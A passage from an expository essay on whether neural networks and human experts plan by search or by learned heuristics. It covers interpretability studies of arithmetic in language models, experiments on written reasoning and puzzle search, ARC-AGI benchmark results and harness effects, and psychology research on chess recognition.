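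This is good evidence that the planning works on unfamiliar levels, but all of these levels share the same rules and kind of goal. The network can plan for targets in new places, which gives it a little of the flexibility Wentworth had in mind. But its weights represent how boxes move in Sokoban, and nobody has shown that it could plan for a different goal, such as gathering the boxes in one corner, without more training. Leela's look-ahead is at least as specialised, since some of it follows the moves of particular chess pieces.

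Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

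## Arithmetic in language models

The Sokoban network built a search out of simple rules. Addition needs no search, because the method taught in school leads straight to the answer, but the answer must be exact. The second-best move in a chess game is often good enough, whereas 94 is wrong if the answer is 95. Arithmetic therefore tests whether many rough rules can combine to give an exact result.

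Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, and nobody builds an arithmetic procedure into them. A model that immediately completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 might have memorised the answer or learned a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models and concluded that the models do something in between, using a "bag of heuristics".

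### Finding the rules

Each model received two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, with no worked examples. These models treat a number of this size as a single unit, so they had to produce the whole answer in one pass rather than digit by digit.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
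| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division problems used whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Half of them had the answer 0, which makes the two weaker models look better than they are.

Most of the analysis concerns the smaller Llama model. To locate the parts that do arithmetic, the team used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues did on the chess network. This meant inserting the outputs of the model's parts on one problem, such as 21 + 17, into its processing of another, such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads, which move information between words, copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, where layers of neurons then produced the answer.

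To check this, the team replaced the activity of all the other parts with its average. The remaining parts scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 means that every part has been averaged away and 1 is the intact model. The scale measures how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score, rather than accuracy, and the team used only problems that the model had solved. The parts they kept included all the layers of neurons, but they then found that 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to give correct answers.

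Next, they charted how strongly each of these 3,200 neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to sums with a 6 in the tens place, to two identical numbers, or to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A program matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated the neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should cover. It matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

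That threshold is strict for narrow rules but loose for broad ones. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on whether the first number was even would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" about 50% of the time. The 91% therefore probably includes some poor fits.

### Switching the rules off

Disabling the neurons gives better evidence. When the team disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because several kinds of rule support each answer and some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers.

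In another test, the team took individual problems, worked out which rules applied to each, and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia, disabling 25 neurons per layer chosen this way reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers could predict from the numbers in a problem which neurons the model needed to solve it, which would be hard to explain if the rules were only a convenient way to describe the model's behaviour.

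### One sum worked by hand

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths in parallel. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits and the stored fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

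This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough estimate favours every number from 88 to 97, that number is 95. Neither rule gives the answer on its own, and the rough estimate can be off by a few without changing the result.

A language model gives every possible answer a score, and each rule can add to the scores of the answers it favours. The model then turns a score *s* into a probability by calculating e<sup>*s*</sup> and dividing by the total for all the answers. Two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198. Suppose, for illustration, that each rule adds 3 points. The answer 95 gets 6 points, 28 other numbers satisfy one rule and get 3, and the remaining 170 get none. The probability of 95 is

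e<sup>6</sup> / (e<sup>6</sup> + 28e<sup>3</sup> + 170) ≈ 36%,

while no other answer has even 2%. If another pair of rules favours exactly the same numbers, every score doubles and the probability of 95 rises to 93%. Extra rules that only repeat what the others say can therefore make a model much more certain.

The model compares 199 candidates here, much as DeepMind's chess network scores every legal move. But it doesn't check any candidate, for example by subtracting 59 from 95, so this is search only in a very weak sense.

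### When the rules disagree

Now add a second rough rule that rounds both numbers to the nearest ten, gets 40 + 60 = 100, and favours 96 to 105. The two rough rules agree only on 96 and 97, and neither of those ends in 5. If all three rules count equally, four answers tie with two votes each:

| Answer | Favoured by |
|---|---|
| 95 | first estimate, last digit |
| 96 | first estimate, second estimate |
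| 97 | first estimate, second estimate |
| 105 | second estimate, last digit |

With a rule favouring the nineties and another favouring multiples of five, 95 would win with four votes, against three for each of the others. Without those two extra rules, a slightly weaker first estimate could give 105 the most votes, and the model would be wrong by exactly ten, with the last digit correct.

Nikankin and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation when they compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was lower. The difference was small, so other causes may matter too.

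### Numbers on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia and a newer Llama model represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles, as one might add hours on a clock.

On a dial with ten marks, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a dial with 100 marks, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The larger dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the ten-mark dial. The larger dial therefore gives a rough position and the smaller one a reliable last digit, much like the two paths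 in Haiku.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, the researchers replaced its activations for one of the numbers with an approximation built from the circles and the number's size. The approximation used only nine components but had about 86% as much effect on the answer as the original activations. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Their evidence was weaker for Llama, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses.

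The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. A neuron whose activity rises and falls every ten numbers will seem to follow a last-digit rule, and one whose activity does so every 100 numbers will seem to follow a rule for a range. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies how models compare measurements with different units, points out that explaining a model's answers by a combination of simple cues doesn't uniquely identify the computation that produced them, which is a reason for caution about all such accounts.

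### How far the rules reach

Haiku also applies its last-digit rule in text that doesn't present a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the rule active when the model was predicting the year in a citation from the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the correct year was 1995. When the team replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. In both cases, the model had to infer from context that adding would help.

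Other evidence suggests this reuse has limits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the connections that carry the numbers in simple sums aren't enough for word problems or computer code. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present.

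When the team asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed no such procedure. Haiku had presumably learned from text how people explain addition, separately from learning to add.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 without tools or written steps. GPT-J solved 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Both scored far higher than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and gave no instructions. All three models did worse on larger numbers. They are small and old by 2026 standards, and none of these studies measured how well today's leading models do under the same conditions.

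*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. The researchers could read the last digit of each number from the model's activations, but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. The researchers note that this test combines two difficulties, since the model has to both represent longer numbers and add them.

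Rough rules that work for 36 + 59 would work less well for longer numbers. An estimate within 5% is good enough when the answer is 95, because only one number in that range ends in 5. If the answer is near 100,000, even an estimate within 1% leaves a range of about 2,000 numbers, and 200 of them have the right last digit. The model then needs many more rules, or a way to reuse the same rules for each digit.

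*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer network trained only on addition. The network handles the digits in parallel, with different procedures for different positions. Quirke and Barez found a rare type of sum on which it does badly. Carrying is a difficulty for any parallel method because a carry from the last digit can change every digit before it, as in 9,999 + 1.

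### The network that learned Othello

Othello is a board game played on 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of every disc, which may have changed several times during the game.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that researchers trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although they never showed it a board, they could train a probe to read the whole position from its activations. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found that a much simpler probe also works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*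 (2024) found that when this internal board was edited, the network almost always switched to moves that were legal in the edited position, so the network uses the board as well as representing it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by four researchers, reports that the network works out the board position with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc at the edge, and certain squares beside it are occupied, then the disc next to it has changed colour. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

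A network can build an accurate model of its world from a collection of local rules, so finding such rules in a network doesn't prove that it lacks a coherent model.

One commenter on the post thought the collection might be close to the best possible solution for a network of this design, since reusing a few general rules isn't obviously more efficient than storing separate conditions for each square. Another suspected that the network hadn't finished learning. Some small networks first memorise their examples and much later switch to a general method, a change researchers call grokking, and OthelloGPT might do the same with more training.

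Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training to see whether its method for arithmetic changed. The rules developed gradually, and disabling them damaged the model's arithmetic at every stage. They found no sign that another method had come first or was replacing the rules. But Pythia was still poor at arithmetic when training ended, so this doesn't show what a better-trained model would do.

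### Can a bag of rules be an algorithm?

School addition is a small collection of rules. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, and each pair may or may not come with a carried 1, so 200 stored facts cover every case. A fact such as "6 and 9 with nothing carried gives 5, carry 1" is no more sophisticated than what researchers found in Haiku. A system that has these facts and an instruction to move one place left and repeat can add numbers of any length. A system made of simple rules can therefore still have a general method.

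The school method is general because it applies the same rules repeatedly, each time using the result of the previous step. Haiku can do some of this in a single pass. When it completes the expression (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but other features detect that the calculation isn't finished and use the 9 in the next step. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do this way before answering.

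A commenter in the Othello discussion proposed a test, based on complexity theory, for whether a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm. A network of fixed size can only handle inputs up to some length, so the test is whether a short description could generate the rules needed for every length. A collection fails if each new length needs a fresh list of unrelated rules. The school method passes easily, while a system that needs a new set of range rules for every extra digit probably fails.

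Correct answers alone can't show which kind of system produced them. The "Kripkean challenge" in the title of the 2026 work on longer numbers refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only been given addition problems with numbers below 57, their correct answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition below 57 and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Tests outside the familiar range can rule out particular alternatives, but never all of them.

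In a related forum debate, one side argued that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics and handle new problems by combining them in new ways. Even a search inside a network would be made of heuristics, and greater ability might require only learning more of them. A critic replied that this explains nothing, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. Anyone can understand the logic gates that make up a computer without knowing what the computer is doing. To make the claim testable, the critic wanted limits on things like how many other heuristics each one can depend on. The defender agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experiments before choosing them.

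Both sides also discussed an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did best with a shift of 13, which is consistent with relying on familiar patterns because that shift is by far the most common online. But it also did better with short shifts than their rarity would suggest. One participant took this as evidence of a general procedure that becomes less reliable with each step. The defender of heuristics thought the model might have a rule for moving one letter forward and a limited ability to repeat it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because repeatedly applying a one-step rule is already a simple algorithm.

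## Language models answering at once and after written reasoning

A language model that answers at once is limited by its fixed number of layers, but one that writes out its reasoning first can build on its own intermediate results. Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Researchers can therefore test the same model on the same problem with different amounts of reasoning, which is hard to do with a person.

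More written reasoning doesn't always mean more search, though. Long multiplication takes many steps but no search. A model asked to find two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 66, however, might do a small search by trying 5 and 12, getting 60, rejecting them and trying 6 and 11. If extra reasoning helps with the multiplication, that shows the value of more steps, but only the second kind of problem tests the value of search.

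### Teaching a small model to search

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) tested this difference on nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. He wrote programs that solved the puzzles, turned the programs' steps into text, and trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to produce similar text. Four kinds of puzzle need little more than a direct calculation, such as writing a number in Roman numerals or converting units. The model got about 99% or more of these right.

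It failed almost completely on cryptarithms, which are sums with symbols in place of digits. Each of Patel's puzzles shows a few equations with two-digit numbers. The solver must work out which digit each symbol stands for, what each disguised operator does, and whether the numbers run backwards. It can't deduce a digit from any single column of an equation, so it has to try an assignment, test it against all the equations, and backtrack if the assignment fails. With three operators, there can be about 50 billion combinations.

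Patel's search program answered 71% of the cryptarithms, and most of the rest had more than one possible answer. The trained model answered between 1% and 7%, although Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search. Rewarding the model for correct answers didn't help either, because it produced too few of them to learn from.

In the lines Patel checked, 97% to 100% of the model's calculations were correct, but the conclusion followed from them only about 16% to 51% of the time, depending on the type of line. The model had learned what a rejection looks like in text without learning when to reject a candidate. In one case, it wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and discarded the right candidate.

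To check that search was the problem, Patel gave the model the same puzzles with the meaning of every symbol revealed, and its accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half the symbols raised it only to 5%, since the model still had to search for the others. The test used only 42 puzzles, but the rise to 57% is far too large to be chance.

The same model did learn some search on another kind of puzzle, which has a hidden rule for changing eight binary digits. Training on Patel's handwritten explanations left its accuracy at around 5%. When he trained it on its own successful attempts instead, accuracy rose from 53% to 68%. Patel thinks his explanations failed because he already knew the answers when he wrote them, so he left out the step of finding the rule.

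The team that won the competition got around the problem by doing most of the search in advance. For cryptarithms, a program worked through the possible equations and listed the candidate solutions for each of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols. The team then trained its model to memorise this list. To solve a puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for one equation and checks them against the others. It scored 92% overall, compared with about 85% for Patel's best model. This is a very pure form of amortised computation, although the model still does a small search at the end.

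Patel studied one set of puzzles and allowed only 7,680 tokens per answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one). DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model that he tested without extra training, solved one cryptarithm in twenty under the same limit. These results show that imitating written searches is a poor way to learn to search, but they leave open whether larger models can search when allowed longer answers.

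### Three levels of difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that a larger model does try out alternatives. They gave language models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could gradually increase, and told the models to write down the full list of moves for every solution they considered. On moderately hard puzzles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote several wrong solutions before a correct one. On easy puzzles, it often found the answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

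The team also ran Claude with and without written reasoning, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, which answers without long reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, every model scored close to zero. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, even though they were mostly well below their length limits.

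Some of the largest puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat that holds three can't get more than five pairs across, yet the original experiment included larger groups. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to smaller groups. They added that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

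Another objection is that some puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates ten tokens per move, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the models' limit of 64,000. The Apple team dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs, but replied that length couldn't explain the failures, because the first mistake usually came much earlier. With ten discs, it typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

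That reply rules out the length limit, but it doesn't show that the models failed to plan. Someone who makes a mistake on 1% of moves will make the first one around the hundredth move on average, and will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake about three times in 100,000 attempts. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a complete collapse on a long enough puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and the collapse remained. But a model can make occasional mistakes even without randomness.

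The Tower of Hanoi doesn't require search. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disc in the same direction on every other turn and, on the turns in between, making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. So the puzzle mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure accurately. This may be why giving the models an explicit solution method barely helped.

River crossing is a better test of search than the Tower of Hanoi, because a crossing can look harmless and still lead to a dead end. Claude almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair river crossing after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of the river puzzle at these sizes. If so, Claude relied partly on familiarity even when it wrote out its reasoning.

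These models all date from early 2025 or before. Models from 2026 can solve longer and less familiar puzzles, including the ARC-AGI-3 games discussed below, so the exact puzzle sizes at which the older models failed no longer matter much.

### Tasks that gain little from reasoning

Written reasoning doesn't help with some tasks, even when their answers are easy to check. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a string of letters reads the same in both directions. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Spelling out the letters may give a model more chances to make a mistake, since it reads text in chunks that often contain several letters.

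Written reasoning also can't make up for a model's unreliability at individual steps. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words. A simple program can do this by counting, without comparing any alternatives. The best model, which used written reasoning, scored 6.75%.

Summarizing, answering factual questions and doing basic arithmetic often take little or no reasoning, according to earlier research cited in *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026). Problems with many steps need more. When Sin and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answer immediately, it solved 46.7% of grade-school word problems but only 8.4% of problems from a February Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament.

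Scores like these also depend on the prompt. Sin and colleagues told models to give the answer first and justify it afterwards. This improved accuracy in about 85% of the 117 combinations of model and test they tried, even though the justification came too late to provide any working. On one school mathematics competition, the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 19.8% to 28.7%. A poor score without written reasoning may therefore underestimate what the model's heuristics can do.

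Training creates a bigger problem for these comparisons. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Turning the reasoning off may be as unfair a test of such a model as making Leela's policy network play without the search it was designed to guide. A model trained with the same effort to answer at once might do better.

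Training can also bias the comparison in the other direction. A model that has practised reasoning through millions of problems may have stored some of the results, so its score at low effort could depend partly on search done during training. Comparing a model's scores at low and high effort can show how much that model relies on written reasoning, but not how good a model made only of heuristics could become.

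### A new rule for every puzzle

Most tests give models plenty of chances to use familiar patterns. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are designed to prevent this by using a different rule for each puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its largest neighbour. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid.

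The first version was vulnerable to mechanical search. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of handwritten operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Most tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that this weakness was one reason for creating ARC-AGI-2. Released in 2025, ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, but its tasks combine several rules or make a rule depend on context.

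The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on over 400 people with no special training to make sure people could solve every task, though not necessarily that any one person could solve them all. The tasks took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, which suggests most people couldn't recognise the answer at a glance.

In ARC Prize's results from mid-2025, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without extended reasoning, both scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The best reasoning model in the same table, Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6%. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. According to a secondary report, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 33.0% at low effort and 85.0% at the highest. If those figures are right, extra reasoning more than doubled the number of tasks it solved.

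The foundation argues that models answering without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. As evidence, it says that the latest such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, though its tasks take a person half a minute. This result is some of the strongest evidence that language models need more than immediate heuristics on unfamiliar problems. It doesn't show that they need search, since written reasoning also gives them more steps to apply a rule they have already guessed.

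High scores on these tests have become harder to interpret. The models receive each grid as numbers. The foundation's prompt never mentioned ARC or its colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers by their correct ARC colours in its reasoning. The foundation suspects that leading models have trained on many similar tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer could have a model invent millions of tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. With enough practice tasks, a model would need much less reasoning on the real test, but the problems would no longer be unfamiliar to it.

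### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has a few buttons, but nobody explains what they do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person typically finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

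(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it, so a score of 100% is well above average. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

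Early scores were very low, even with written reasoning. The best model at the test's release scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found many cases where familiar patterns misled them. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted actions on moves that would make sense in that game. In one game, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from that mistake on the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

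These models could form a theory and test it, which is a kind of search, but they tended to choose theories by superficial resemblance and then keep them. Their heuristics supplied bad candidates, which limited how well the search could work.

### GPT-6 Astra at different efforts

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on 55 unpublished games, at six levels of effort and with two harnesses, the programs that show the model each state of the game and pass its moves back.

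| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It carries forward any notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

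OpenAI had already shown how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up without any one company's settings to keep comparisons fair.

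Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other, so the gain is weaker evidence for deliberation than it would be on its own. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness probably went into recovering what the model had already worked out. When the model could build on its earlier work, it needed very little new reasoning for each move.

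Strangely, Astra did twice as well with no effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but its published instructions, which tell the model that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", suggest a reason. With private reasoning switched off, Astra could still write its working in the reply, where the harness would keep it. At low effort, it may have put more of it into private reasoning, which the harness then discarded.

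The costs are consistent with this explanation. In the Standard harness, the no-effort run cost about $49,800, while the maximum-effort run cost $26,100. The no-effort run was also the most expensive with the Provider Adapter. Extra moves could account for some of the difference, but the no-effort runs clearly weren't producing cheap, instant answers.

Astra also used its notes to plan. In one game, it wrote down three changes to make, in order, to different parts of a mechanism, using a shorthand it had made up for the game. ARC Prize doesn't say what effort setting produced that note. If Astra wrote similar notes with private reasoning switched off, the 96.7% score reflects written planning as well as heuristics.

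### Trial and error as search

A player who writes nothing down can still search by pressing a button, seeing what happens and trying another if the result is bad. In ARC-AGI-3, some games have an undo button, and a player who loses can restart the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action and never goes back further than the start of the current level.

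An early competition with these games allowed much more of this kind of search. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the competition ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, enough to explore many possibilities systematically without understanding them.

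Under the current scoring, Astra would have scored about 83% if it had needed just 10% more actions than the human baseline on every level, so its 96.7% at no reasoning effort can't have come from much more trial and error than people use. At maximum effort with the same harness, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The human baseline also includes exploration, however, since people have to press the buttons to learn what each one does. So some search remains in the game, and it may contribute a lot to Astra's performance at no effort, because one well-chosen experiment can eliminate many theories at once. Nobody has yet measured how much of that performance comes from these experiments, from reasoning written in its replies, from planning inside the network, or from heuristics that pick out the right theory almost immediately.

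Models can also use another program to search. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built separate tools for each game, including search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that does this routinely. After working out the rules of a level, it writes a search program in Python, runs it and plays the resulting moves. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games, typically with 77% as many actions as the human baseline. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, so this result isn't comparable with Astra's score. The language model in such an agent has to identify what kind of search a level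 needs, while ordinary code generates and compares the possible moves.

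## Recognition and look-ahead in human chess players

A language model with a coding tool can hand its search to another program, but a chess player at the board has to search in her head, which is slow. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong players win because they look further ahead or because they recognise good moves sooner. Psychologists can't switch off a player's search as researchers can with a chess program, so they have relied on what players say and remember, and on how they play when time is short.

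Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. According to Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the best players didn't consider many more moves than the weaker ones, but they turned to promising moves much earlier. De Groot thought Max Euwe, a world champion of the 1930s, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before choosing.

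The weaker players in this comparison were still experts, so it provides little evidence about beginners. Also, people can report only the thoughts they notice. Dennis Holding, a psychologist who believed search mattered more, argued that the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect differences between grandmasters and amateurs.

### Real and scrambled positions

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces, all three players placed only three or four correctly.

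Chase and Simon concluded that the master's advantage came from seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than from a better memory in general. One common chunk is a castled king with a rook beside it and three pawns in front. Someone who knows this arrangement can remember five pieces as one item, much as a reader remembers "elephant" as a word instead of eight letters. A scrambled board contains few familiar groups, so the master had to remember it piece by piece.

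The original experiment had only one master, but many researchers have repeated it. Their results show that strong players keep a small advantage on scrambled boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces occur by chance.

Chase and Simon's theory also had to explain how remembering a position helps a player choose a move. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) quotes Chase and Simon's proposal that each familiar pattern is the condition of a rule, and that recognising the pattern brings a move to mind. For example, a player who sees a column with no pawns on it thinks of putting a rook there. These are if-then rules like the ones Lenat wrote for AM, except that players learn most of them without putting them into words.

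Estimates based on computer models of recall suggest that a master knows around 50,000 chunks. Simon and Chase thought becoming a master took 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice, so a player would have to learn between one and five chunks an hour. The time needed varies widely, however. Chang and Lane cite one player who became a master after 3,000 hours and another who needed 23,600.

A chunk of four or five pieces may be too small to indicate a good move, since the same group can occur in thousands of positions that call for different plans. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accepted Holding's complaint that the original theory had underestimated the size of chunks. In their revised theory, frequently encountered chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the positions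 of a dozen pieces and leave a slot for a bishop's position. Their experiments in *Expert Chess Memory* supported this revision, since masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

### Playing with little time

If chess skill depends mostly on recognition, strong players should play nearly as well when they have little time to calculate. Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played national teams of four to eight people simultaneously. At the usual tournament pace of about three minutes a move, he would have had between 22 and 45 seconds for each move against each opponent.

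Kasparov's median performance in these matches, including four that Gobet and Simon added later, corresponded to a rating of 2682. They considered the drop from his usual rating small. Critics replied that a drop of 100 points, roughly what the original analysis found, would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth. By the Elo formula, he would then have scored about 36% against a player at his usual rating. The size of the drop is also uncertain because his results varied widely between matches, with the middle half spanning about 200 points.

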